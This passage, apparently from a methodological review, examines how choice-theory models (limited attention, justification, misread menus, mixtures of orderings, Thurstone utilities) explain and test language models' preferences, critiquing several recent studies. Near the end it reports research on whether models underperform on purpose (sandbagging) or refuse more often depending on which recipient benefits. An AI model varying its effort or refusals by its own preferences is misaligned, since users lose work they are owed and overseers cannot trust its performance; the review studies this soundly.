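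A stricter version assumes that the chooser always considers at least two options. Every pairwise choice then reveals a preference, so the model can no longer explain pairwise cycles such as the running example. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, argue that the standard model reveals little about what is good for the chooser, and they add such a minimum. The assumption seems reasonable for an assistant comparing two short drafts, since both are in its prompt, but it is less reliable for an agent choosing among hundreds of products.

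In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, position often decided the open-weight models' choices between equally attractive portfolios, but never when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. A model that overlooked whichever option came second would sometimes have missed the better portfolio, so position seems to have given one option a small advantage rather than hidden the other.

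### Options that the chooser cannot justify

A chooser may consider an option, prefer it, and still not pick it for lack of an acceptable reason. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, describe someone who chooses a film over work, but chooses work when she could also visit a relative in hospital. She likes the film best and the hospital visit least. One of her rationales is that work is pressing, which puts work first. The other is that work can wait, which ranks the visit first, the film second and work last. When she can choose only between the film and work, the second rationale justifies the film. When she can also visit the hospital, that rationale justifies the visit instead. She can then justify only work or the visit, and she picks work because she likes it more.

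As in Ridout's model, an option is justifiable if some rationale ranks it first on the menu, but here the rationales need not compare every pair of options. If an option is justifiable in a large menu, it is also justifiable in any subset of that menu that contains it. The same restriction applies in overwhelming choice.

The assistant in the running example picks c from {a,b,c}, so c must be justifiable there, and therefore also in {b,c}. It picks b from {b,c}, so it ranks b above c. These choices don't restrict where a ranks, so three orderings fit: a, b, c; b, a, c; and b, c, a. Cherepanov and colleagues propose rejecting orderings that require more constraints than necessary. This eliminates the ordering b, a, c, which requires all the constraints that b, c, a requires and two more.

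Outside information can narrow the possible orderings further. If the tester knows that the assistant could have justified a in {a,c}, for instance because its guidelines expressly allow that reply, then choosing c shows that the assistant ranks c above a, which leaves only the ordering b, c, a.

This version of the model also fits all 24 records on three options, but its restriction is not always realistic. Cherepanov and colleagues discuss an example by Sen in which a polite guest avoids the most comfortable chair and takes the second most comfortable. If the most comfortable chair is removed, the guest's choice becomes the most comfortable one left, and the guest can no longer justify taking it.

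Ridout's model leaves only the ordering b, c, a because it requires every justifiable ordering to be complete. Suppose the assistant truly ranked a above c. It picks c from {a,c}, so a would have to be unjustifiable there, and every justifiable ordering would have to rank c above a. None of these orderings would put a first in {a,b,c}, so removing a could not change which replies are justifiable. But removing a changes the pick from c to b. The assistant must therefore truly rank c above a, as well as b above c.

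Ridout applies the model to an experiment on hiring for a traditionally male job. In one version, the male candidate had more education and the female candidate had more experience. In the other, the reverse was true. People tended to choose the man in both versions and cited whichever qualification he was stronger in. A chooser who prefers men but needs a respectable reason would behave this way. If the woman had slightly more education and equal experience, the same chooser would have no respectable reason to choose the man and would have to pick her.

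People may also try to justify what they have already done. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) describe Bob, who pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game he values at $180. On the day of the game there is a snowstorm, and he would pay $200 to avoid the drive. Going leaves him $20 worse off than staying at home, but if he goes, he can exaggerate his love of basketball and tell himself that buying the ticket was right. The model gives weight γ to this wish to justify the purchase and 1 − γ to his actual interests. Staying at home is worth −100 to him and going is worth −120(1 − γ), so he goes if γ is greater than one sixth. With a free ticket he would stay at home. If an assistant's earlier picks influenced its later ones in this way, asking it several questions in one conversation would give different results from asking each in a new conversation.

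### Misread menus

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI agent that may misunderstand which options are available, leaving some out or adding others. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The user means papers in economics journals, but the agent interprets the category more broadly and recommends one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

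An interpretation operator I turns each menu S into I(S), the options the agent takes the menu to contain. The agent picks the option in I(S) that it ranks highest. The operator must be monotonic, meaning that if S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T). For example, an agent may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", but if it counts something as economics, it must also count it as social science.

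Monotonicity means that an option picked from a small menu also belongs to the agent's reading of any larger menu that contains the small one. If the agent picks x from the small menu and y from the larger one, it ranks y above x. Kops and Tsakas prove that an agent's recommendations fit the model exactly when these inferred rankings contain no cycle, a condition they call No Shifted Cycles. Formally, suppose each menu Sᵢ is part of a menu Tᵢ, for i from 1 to n + 1. If the agent picks xᵢ from Sᵢ for every i, and xᵢ₊₁ from Tᵢ for every i up to n, then it must not pick x₁ from Tₙ₊₁.

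Several orderings usually fit an agent's choices, so its recommendations could all agree with the user's preferences even though the agent ranks the options differently. A tester can be sure that the agent considers an option in menu T only if the agent has picked that option from T or from a smaller menu within T.

Kops and Tsakas also study a stricter condition, double monotonicity, which requires that I(S) is part of I(T) only when S is part of T. The choices then determine both the ordering and the operator. The agent can still misread options, but only through a consistent relabelling, in which it mistakes each option for another. In their example, the agent ranks three options 1, 2, 3 but reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3, and 3 as 1.

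| Menu offered | Menu as the agent reads it | Pick | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {2} | 2 | no |
| {2} | {3} | 3 | no |
| {3} | {1} | 1 | no |
| {1,2} | {2,3} | 2 | yes |
| {2,3} | {1,3} | 1 | no |
| {1,3} | {1,2} | 1 | yes |
| {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} | 1 | yes |

The agent follows its ordering in all seven picks, but four of them are not on the menu. If a tester discarded those four as invalid, the other three would look contradictory, because the agent picks 2 over 1 but picks 1 from the full menu.

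If an agent always picks something from the menu, even when there is only one option, the model can explain only choices that a single ordering could also explain. Under the model, an agent that picks x from {x} must consider x on every menu that contains it. The agent therefore considers every option and picks the one it ranks highest.

This makes the model easy to test on the running example. The assistant picks b from {b,c} and c from {a,b,c}, so it ranks c above b. If it also picked c when c was the only reply, c would belong to its reading of {b,c}, and picking b there would mean it ranks b above c, which is a contradiction. The model can therefore explain the four answers only if the assistant, offered c alone, gives a different reply. That would be strange when the drafts are in the prompt, but it is more plausible for an agent that has to retrieve the options itself from a description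 such as "papers from the economics literature".

### Different preferences from the same answers

Each explanation gives a different account of what the assistant prefers.

| Explanation | What the four answers reveal | Orderings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | c above a | c, a, b; c, b, a; b, c, a |
| Justification by rationales that may be incomplete | b above c | a, b, c; b, a, c; b, c, a |
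| Justification by complete orderings | b above c, and c above a | b, c, a |
| Shortlist with transitive criteria | b above c, and c above a, by the deciding criterion | b, c, a |
| Misread menu | c above a and b | c, a, b; c, b, a |

The models disagree about what it means when an assistant chooses b from {b,c} and c from {a,b,c}. Under both justification models, these choices imply that b ranks above c, because the assistant could have justified c in the smaller menu too. Under the misreading model, they imply that c ranks above b, because the assistant still considers b in the larger menu. Under limited attention, they imply that c ranks above a, but they don't settle the order of b and c. Without the filter, the assistant would therefore choose b under complete justification, c under misreading, and either b or c under limited attention.

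Explaining each menu's choice by a different ordering doesn't answer that question. One ordering puts c first and the other ranks b above c, and we have no more reason to treat one as the assistant's real preference than the other.

Choices also cannot always distinguish an explanation by several orderings from one by a filter. Carpentiere and Petralia prove that a shortlist with transitive criteria explains exactly the same choices as a special case of limited attention, in which the chooser considers only the options that take the least effort to examine. In the running example, the assistant may reject b because a is less harmful, or may never examine b because a is easier to assess. No further choices from these or any other menus would distinguish the two explanations, but both give the ordering b, c, a.

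### Telling the explanations apart

Adding a fourth reply, d, would distinguish between most of the other explanations. The table shows which ones could still fit after each additional result.

| Additional result | Limited attention | Incomplete rationales | Complete orderings | Misread menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c when c is the only reply | fits | fits | fits | ruled out |
| b from {a,b,c,d} | fits | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
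| a from {a,c,d} and d from {a,d} | ruled out | fits | ruled out | ruled out |

If the assistant picks b from all four replies, then b must also be justifiable in {a,b,c}. The assistant picked c there, so it would have to rank c above b, which contradicts the earlier inference. Under limited attention, we can infer only that b ranks above d. A model that allows a new ordering for each menu is consistent with all three results, because three orderings can explain any record of choices on four options.

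A tester can also try to remove the filter by having the assistant summarise every reply before it picks one. If it had been overlooking b and its ordering is b, c, a, it should now pick b from {a,b} and {a,b,c}. If it had been overlooking c and its ordering is c, a, b, it should now pick c from {b,c}. If it had instead been rejecting replies it couldn't justify, summaries should change nothing, but a guideline that expressly permits b should lead it to pick b over a. Writing before choosing can change a model's choices for other reasons, so the tester also needs a control. This could be the menu {a,c}, because every ordering that fits limited attention ranks c above a.

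Records of what the chooser examined would help too. For human choosers, Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking and data from online shops. If the chooser is an AI agent that shops online, the log of product pages it opened could serve as this record. If the log shows that the agent read about y and then bought x, a tester who accepts the limited-attention model can conclude that the agent ranks x above y, without removing y from the menu.

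A search found no study that fits any of these filter models to an AI system's choices, and Kops and Tsakas leave such tests to future work. Experiments that offer only pairs of options cannot test limited attention or justification, because testing either model requires comparing choices from a menu with choices from a smaller menu inside it. The fifty-item experiment by Chawla and colleagues and the moral choices collected by Wasson and colleagues are therefore not evidence for or against either model.

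The experiment in which GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose among Apple Watches would be a better starting point. It covers every pair and every triple, which gives 2,448 comparisons between a triple and a pair for each model. A tester could apply the inference rules to the most frequent picks and look for cycles. But the experiment shuffles the watches on every run, so a model that reads only the start of a list would overlook different watches each time. The tester would have to analyse each listing order separately to detect that kind of filter.

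## Testing explanations on choices they have not seen

A shortlist, a group of voters and an ordering with a filter can all reproduce the running example's four answers, so fit alone cannot show which of them describes the assistant. Some models, such as limited attention, would have fitted any four answers. A better test is to fit each model to some of the choices and check how well it predicts the rest.

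### What to hold back

Suppose the tester has seen only that the assistant picks a from {a,b} and b from {b,c}. The only single ordering that fits ranks a over b over c, which predicts a from both {a,c} and {a,b,c}. The assistant picks c from both, so the prediction fails. A model with a new ordering for every menu allows any pick from either menu, so it cannot fail. A shortlist also allows either pick from {a,c}, so only the single ordering could have been wrong about that menu. Once the assistant has picked c there, a shortlist allows any pick from {a,b,c}.

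When choices vary between runs, the tester can hold back some runs of every pair or all the runs of some pairs. Suppose the assistant has answered each pair 100 times. If the tester holds back 20 runs of each pair, a list of the choice frequencies in the other 80 will predict them well without explaining anything. If the tester instead holds back every answer about x and y, a model has to estimate p(x,y) from how often the assistant chose each of them over other options, which works only if the choices have some structure that carries over from one pair to another.

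A model can predict choices well even when its assumptions are false. Aguiar and Kashaev trained Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, on 40,000 simulated consumers whose purchases all satisfied the generalised axiom. They then used it to predict the last 15 rounds of each real participant's purchases from the first 35. The extra training reduced the error in the predicted bundles by 31 percent for the next round and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15 rounds. The forecasts improved even though most participants violated the axiom, and so did not follow a single ordering. Some of the improvement may have little to do with consistency, since the simulated consumers also spent their whole budget and tended to buy less of a good when its price rose.

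### Credit for ruling things out

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten analysed a simple score for comparing models that differ in flexibility. The score is the share of actual records that a model explains minus the share of all possible records that it could explain. A model that can explain everything scores zero, and any model applied to random choices scores zero on average.

Suppose an assistant is given 100 sets of three replies, and chooses from each pair in a set and from all three replies together. In 60 sets, its choices follow an ordering. In 30, its pairwise choices form a cycle. In the other ten, its pairwise choices fit an ordering, but from all three replies it picks the one ranked second (six sets) or last (four sets).

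| Model | Possible records explained | Actual records explained | Selten's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordering | 6 of 24 (0.25) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Shortlist | 12 of 24 (0.50) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Justification by complete orderings | 18 of 24 (0.75) | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Limited attention | 24 of 24 (1.00) | 1.00 | 0 |

Limited attention fits perfectly and gets the lowest score. The shortlist narrowly beats the single ordering because these invented results contain more cycles than random choices would.

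The score also applies to the 60 sets of moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected. Weak stochastic transitivity scores about 0.60, because 36 of the 60 sets satisfy it and only 0.24 percent of random sets would. A mixture of orderings scores at most 0.22, because only 13 of the 60 fit it.

Selten's score treats a near miss as a complete failure. Drew Fudenberg and several co-authors have proposed two measures that give partial credit. The first, completeness, compares a model's prediction error with the error of a naive guess and with the lowest error that any model could achieve from the same information:

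completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

Suppose p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) are all 0.8. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the answer, where an answer counts as 1 if the favoured option wins and 0 if it loses. Predicting 0.5 for every pair gives an error of 0.25. Predicting 0.8 gives 0.16, and no model can do better because the individual answers vary. A Bradley–Terry model must treat the three options as tied, so it predicts 0.5 and its completeness is zero. A mixture of orderings must satisfy the triangle condition, which limits the sum of the three probabilities to 2. Its best prediction is therefore two thirds for each pair, which gives an error of 0.178 and a completeness of 0.80.

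No mixture of orderings can have produced these choices, because their probabilities add up to 2.4. A mixture still achieves four fifths of the largest possible improvement over guessing. It can therefore predict far better than a single-score model even when it is false.

The other measure, restrictiveness, shows how much of that success comes from flexibility. The researcher draws many sets of choice probabilities at random, fits the model to each, and divides its average error by the average error of the naive guess. A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that does no better than the guess scores 1. With three options and probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, mixtures of orderings score only about 0.04 on squared error. They closely fit almost any set of probabilities for the three pairs, so a completeness of 0.80 is weak evidence for them. A Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive,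 because the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over c determine the probability of choosing a over c. Adding options constrains mixtures more, because the triangle condition applies to every set of three.

### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

The simplest explanation to test is a single ordering with noise. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such an ordering to the choices of each of 23 language models. The options were 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two events and asked the model which it would prefer.

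The researchers used a Thurstone model in which the utility of an outcome o varies from one choice to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and standard deviation σ(o). The chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean one point higher than y and both standard deviations are 1, then p(x,y) is 0.76. The means give the ordering.

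Mazeika and colleagues asked a language model about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, collecting ten answers in each listing order. They used the answers to estimate a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all. They started with a few random pairs, fitted the statistical model, and then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar means and few comparisons so far. To test the fit, they drew other pairs at random and checked how often the language model's majority choice was the outcome with the higher mean.

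The fitted means predicted 92.0 percent of these held-out choices for GPT-4o and 50.3 percent for a simulated chooser that tossed a coin each time. Accuracy rose with a language model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76, and cycles became rarer. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle drops below 1 percent in the largest models. GPT-4o does not seem to be one of these, because they give its log probability of a cycle as −1.61, which is about 2.5 percent if the logarithm is base 10 and 20 percent if it is natural.

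Lotteries provide a stricter test than pairwise accuracy, because a ranking does not determine how utilities should combine. If a model's choices follow expected utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. The gap between the fitted and expected utilities of such lotteries was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87. The researchers also tried to predict the utilities from the numbers a language model computes internally while reading an outcome. A simple linear formula barely beat chance for a small Llama model but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities for a large one. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent with scale.

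"Scale" in these charts is the MMLU score. The correlations show that more capable models are more consistent, perhaps partly because weaker models misunderstand some of the descriptions. The ranking seems robust to wording, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, altered spelling and punctuation, or relabelled the options.

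The order in which the outcomes were listed had more effect. When GPT-4o had no firm choice, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a language model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o always answers A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but picks the same outcome in either order when the sum is $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging the answers from the two orders turns "always A" into a tie, and across many models this made predictions of held-out choices more accurate.

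The improvement would also occur if the model had a slight preference that its position bias outweighed. Changing the sum slightly would help distinguish this case from indifference. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,500 over the car in both listing orders. If it still answers A both times, either the position bias is outweighing a preference or the two options are unranked.

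Chawla and colleagues cite *Utility Engineering* as the most direct example of treating contradictions as noise around one ranking. They argue that their test of strong stochastic transitivity rules out all such models, but the test assumes equal noise for every option. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own standard deviation, so only a cycle in the true majority choices would refute it.

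### How cycles survive at high accuracy

Accuracy on pairs is a poor way to look for such cycles. Suppose an assistant's majority answers about 50 options follow an ordering except for one cycle among three neighbours. The best ordering gets two of the cycle's three pairs right, so it correctly predicts 1,224 of the 1,225 pairs, or 99.9 percent, even though more runs would confirm that the cycle is real.

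A single reversed pair can put every option in a cycle. Suppose choices among 50 options follow an ordering, except that the last option beats the first. The first option beats each of the 48 in between, and each of those beats the last, so there are 48 cycles of three that together include all 50 options. The ordering still gets 1,224 of the 1,225 pairs right. Counting cycles in a sample might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 300 of the 19,600 sets of three would miss all 48 cycles about half the time.

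If GPT-4o's 92 percent holds across all the pairs of outcomes, its majority answer goes against the fitted means in about 10,000 of them. Many of these are probably close calls, in which 20 answers can easily produce the wrong majority. To find out how many, the researcher could simulate a chooser that follows the fitted utilities exactly, generate 20 answers per pair, and fit the Thurstone model to those answers. If this chooser also scored 92 percent, noise alone could explain GPT-4o's errors, but if it scored 98 percent, most of them would need another explanation. To calculate completeness, the researcher could use the simulated chooser's error as the lowest possible error and the coin-tossing chooser's error as the naive one.

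### A mixture of up to five orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from several orderings. In their model, each ordering is a component with its own set of Bradley–Terry scores, and every answer comes about as follows:

1. The chooser draws a component k with probability πₖ.
2. With probability αₖ, it ignores the options and tosses a fair coin.
3. Otherwise, it compares the two options using component k's scores, θᵢₖ and θⱼₖ.

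The probability of choosing i over j is therefore

p(i,j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))].

With three components of equal weight, widely spaced scores and no coin tosses, this reproduces the voting example, in which p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) are all two thirds. If a coin toss decides each component's choice a tenth of the time, the probabilities fall to 0.65.

In a plain Bradley–Terry model, a large enough lead in score makes a choice practically certain. Adding the coin toss with α = 0.2 caps the probability at 0.9, however large the lead, so the model can describe a chooser that has a clear ranking but sometimes ignores it.

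The researchers allowed up to five components and used a prior that favours putting most of the weight on a few of them. They summarise the result by the effective number of orderings,

exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ).

Two components with equal weight give 2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The formula uses only the weights, so two components that rank the options almost identically give the same result as two with the same weights that rank them in opposite ways.

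The table gives the estimates for each language model and for people's answers to the moral dilemmas. A dagger marks fits that failed the researchers' checks on whether the estimation had settled.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
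| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human data come from visitors to the Moral Machine website. The fit divides their answers into three components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The largest ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second ranks doctors, executives and people who cross legally above children and pregnant women. The third has no clear interpretation. The weights are shares of answers, not people. The fit uses only the total number of wins in each pair, so it cannot show whether 59 percent of visitors held the first ordering or individual visitors switched between orderings.

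Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B, an older model from the same family, has two components that match neither of the main human ones. One of Gemma 3's components spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. Chawla and colleagues call Gemma 3 more internally varied than people because its two components differ more strongly, even though its effective number is lower.

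Comparing only overall rankings can hide differences and similarities between models' components. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings for the moral dilemmas, but some of their components differ. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but some similar components.

### The test on held-out pairs

For 50 options, a model with five components has up to 254 adjustable numbers, while a single Bradley–Terry model has 49. The larger model will almost always fit the data better, so Chawla and colleagues tested its predictions with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 1,225 pairs at random into five groups of about 245. They fitted each model to four of the groups, leaving out all answers about pairs in the fifth, and then predicted the choice probabilities for those pairs. They did this five times, holding out a different group each time.

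The mixture did at least as well as a Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses, in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The researchers show the gains in a chart but give neither the values nor an estimate of the lowest possible error, so a reader cannot work out how complete the mixture is.

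Chawla and colleagues' estimates contradict their explanation of the pattern, which is that the fits for jokes and city populations have close to one component. For jokes, five of the seven language models have an effective number of components of at least 1.6, and the researchers say elsewhere that five of the seven have several components on this task. For city populations, four of the seven are above 2. The average across models is 2.3 for populations and 2.4 for half-lives, yet the gains are small for populations and large for half-lives. On jokes and populations, some of the extra components may describe details of the fitted pairs that do not carry over to new pairs.

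The comparison also omits an important alternative, a single ordering with unequal noise. Bradley–Terry assumes the same noise for every option, so the mixture could predict better than it by allowing some options to vary more than others. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used also allows unequal noise, with only two numbers per option. A mixture could improve the predictions even if both components ranked the options identically. If one component has closely spaced scores and the other widely spaced ones, their mixture gives a curve for choice probabilities with a different shape from Bradley–Terry's.

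### Whether the components are really different orderings

Choices that clearly break the triangle condition would refute the mixture, even if it predicts well. The cycle in the running example breaks the condition because its probabilities sum to 3, above the limit of 2. GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman may also break it. For example, its probabilities would sum to 2.1 if two were 0.6 and the third were 0.9. Chawla and colleagues do not report these probabilities or count how many sets of three break the condition.

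Menus of three would provide another test. Any ordering that puts c first among a, b and c also puts c above b, so a fixed mixture of orderings cannot pick c more often from {a,b,c} than from {b,c}. The assistant in the running example violates this limit, since it never picks c from {b,c} but always picks it from {a,b,c}. A tester could fit the mixture to pairs alone and check whether it predicts the picks from triples, where its predictions differ from those of shortlists and filters.

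The fits leave many known contradictions unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the effective number of orderings is 1.00, meaning the procedure found only one. All eight failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity even with the prompt and listing order fixed. They include Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3 7B's choices on half-lives, and the second had one of the largest excess deficits in the study. Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the correlation between the excess deficit and the effective number of orderings is only about 0.3.

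This mismatch may arise because the contradictions break the triangle condition, in which case adding orderings helps little, or because they come from unequal noise around one ordering. Pooling data across prompts and listing orders may also have hidden some contradictions or created extra components. Fitting the mixture to three prompts and predicting choices on the fourth would show whether the components persist when the wording changes.

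At the other extreme, some estimates are close to the maximum of five. DeepSeek-R1 14B has an effective number of 4.89 for moral dilemmas, and OLMo 3 7B has 4.86 for city populations. In these cases all five components have similar weights, and a fit with a higher limit might have used more. The reported uncertainty ranges are very narrow (4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek), but they assume that the five-component model is correct.

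Chawla and colleagues checked their method on artificial choices from mixtures with known components. The correlation between the true and estimated scores was 1.00 with one component and 0.95 with five in the example they show, where the smaller components were estimated least accurately. The method did worst when coin tosses dominated or when many components had similar scores. They describe recovery as faithful for up to four components, but the artificial mixtures they list had one, two, three or five. All the artificial data also came from the mixture model itself. Applying the method to choices from a single ordering with unequal noise would show how many components it finds in that case.

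The factual questions make it harder to interpret the components as values. City populations and half-lives have correct answers, yet several language models show as many orderings on these questions as on the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues attribute the orderings on factual questions to structured confusion (persistent errors about particular items) and the components in moral and aesthetic choices to plural values. That distinction comes from the subject of the questions, since the fitted numbers look much the same in both cases. They acknowledge that their components need independent validation, and suggest studying the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

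DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, would be a good place to start. Two components with 41 percent of the weight between them rank Denver third among the 50 cities, while the component with the most weight ranks it 41st. If the other cities keep their places, Denver beats almost any mid-sized city in about 40 percent of runs. A single ordering with a very large standard deviation for Denver would predict nearly the same rate. The model's written reasoning could distinguish the two explanations. If it treats Denver as one of the largest cities in about two runs out of five and as one of the smallest in most of the others, several orderings describe its choices well. If it gives Denver a different population each time, a single ordering with a large standard deviation for Denver is the better description.

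## Whether fitted preferences predict other behaviour

Held-out pairs closely resemble the pairs a tester fits a model to, with the same wording, the same kind of option and the same task of naming one of two. Suppose an assistant's choices between charities rank charity a above charity b. A tester can check the ranking on new pairs of charities, or ask for the same judgement in another format, such as dividing $1,000 among all the charities. A harder test is whether the ranking predicts what the assistant does when nobody asks it to choose, such as whether it writes a better fundraising letter for a than for b.

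### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models from two developers, using 72 possible donation recipients as the options. The paper names neither the models nor the recipients. For each of the 2,556 pairs, the researchers asked five times which recipient has the most positive impact on the world. In separate queries, each model ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The rankings from the two formats agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

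These correlations do not show that one ordering explains the individual choices. The researchers converted the pairwise choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players, but updated each score only once from a common starting value. A recipient's score therefore depends only on how many comparisons it won, much like a Borda count. Counting wins produces a ranking even when the choices contain many cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

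The researchers then played a user who had won the lottery and wanted advice on donating the money. In another test, the user needed the answer to a reading question to win $1,000 for one of the recipients. The table gives rank correlations with the preference ranking. For refusals, a positive figure means the model refused more often for lower-ranked recipients.

| Model | Advice on pairs | Division of $100,000 | Refusals to advise | Reading accuracy |
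|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

The advice matches the ranking almost perfectly, but the two questions are similar. A model that judges one recipient to do more good than another will naturally advise a user to give to that recipient. The prompt to divide $100,000 also includes an instruction to give larger sums to the more useful recipients. These results are therefore good evidence that the ranking carries over to a new format, but weaker evidence that it guides other behaviour.

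Refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The researchers repeated each request until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts when either recipient ranked low, and disproportionately many when both did. Declining to recommend either of two poor charities may be good advice. Still, because refusals varied with the recipients' rankings, discarding them when collecting choices could bias the data.

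On the reading questions, models B and C were more accurate when a correct answer would benefit a recipient they ranked highly. Model D tended to be less accurate in those cases, and A and E showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny even where the correlation was high. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent to 89.5 percent between its least and most preferred recipients. Its rank correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rises along the ranking, not by how much.

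Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks that require software tools, comparing each model's five highest-ranked recipients with its five lowest. They found no significant differences on 53 general research tasks or 16 hacking challenges. The research tasks had 1,325 attempts for each group, so sampling error alone could be nearly two percentage points, and an effect as small as Model C's would have gone unnoticed. The researchers state that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, and think the results probably reflect associations learned in training more than any pursuit of goals.

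### Better rewards for the same work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. For each model, they fitted four Thurstone rankings, which covered saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies.

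The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest of the 28 accuracies was 0.889. Some of those choices were easy to predict because outcomes in the first three groups also differ in how many lives they save, and every model almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, identical except that one used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other used one from the bottom third. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and ranking, for a total of 8,400 comparisons.

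Three other language models judged each pair of entries in both orders without seeing the reward, and the majority decided. The researchers repeated the procedure with other changes to the prompt to check that the tasks and judges could reveal a difference in quality. The last column gives the number of model-task combinations with a clear effect in the expected direction.

| Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Decided comparisons won by prompt 1 (95% interval) | Clear effects, of 28 |
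|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward | Low-ranked reward | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 0 |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 25 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 10 |
| Harmful reward | No reward | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | – |

A high-ranked reward made no detectable difference on any task. Its share of wins ranged from 47.9 percent for translations to 53.8 percent for grant abstracts, and each interval included 50 percent.

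The result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The judges reached a decision on only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons, or about 138 for each combination of model and task. With the correction for 28 tests, the high-ranked reward would have needed to win roughly 64 percent of a combination's decided comparisons to count as a clear effect. The pooled interval, which puts the advantage of a high-ranked reward at 3.6 points or less, is therefore more informative than the fact that none of the 28 combinations showed a clear effect. A difference the size of Model C's on the reading questions could easily be present, so the two studies do not conflict.

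### What the controls rule out

Entries written after a request for effort easily beat those written for the ordinary prompt, which shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Entries written for a high-ranked reward won only 48.6 percent of comparisons against the same ordinary prompt. However, that prompt also included the promise of a good outcome, healthcare at a children's hospital.

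The rewards were not too similar either, since the gap in fitted utility between the paired outcomes averaged 2.18. With that gap, a model would pick the higher-ranked outcome about 94 percent of the time if the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of 1. Larger gaps did not reliably produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

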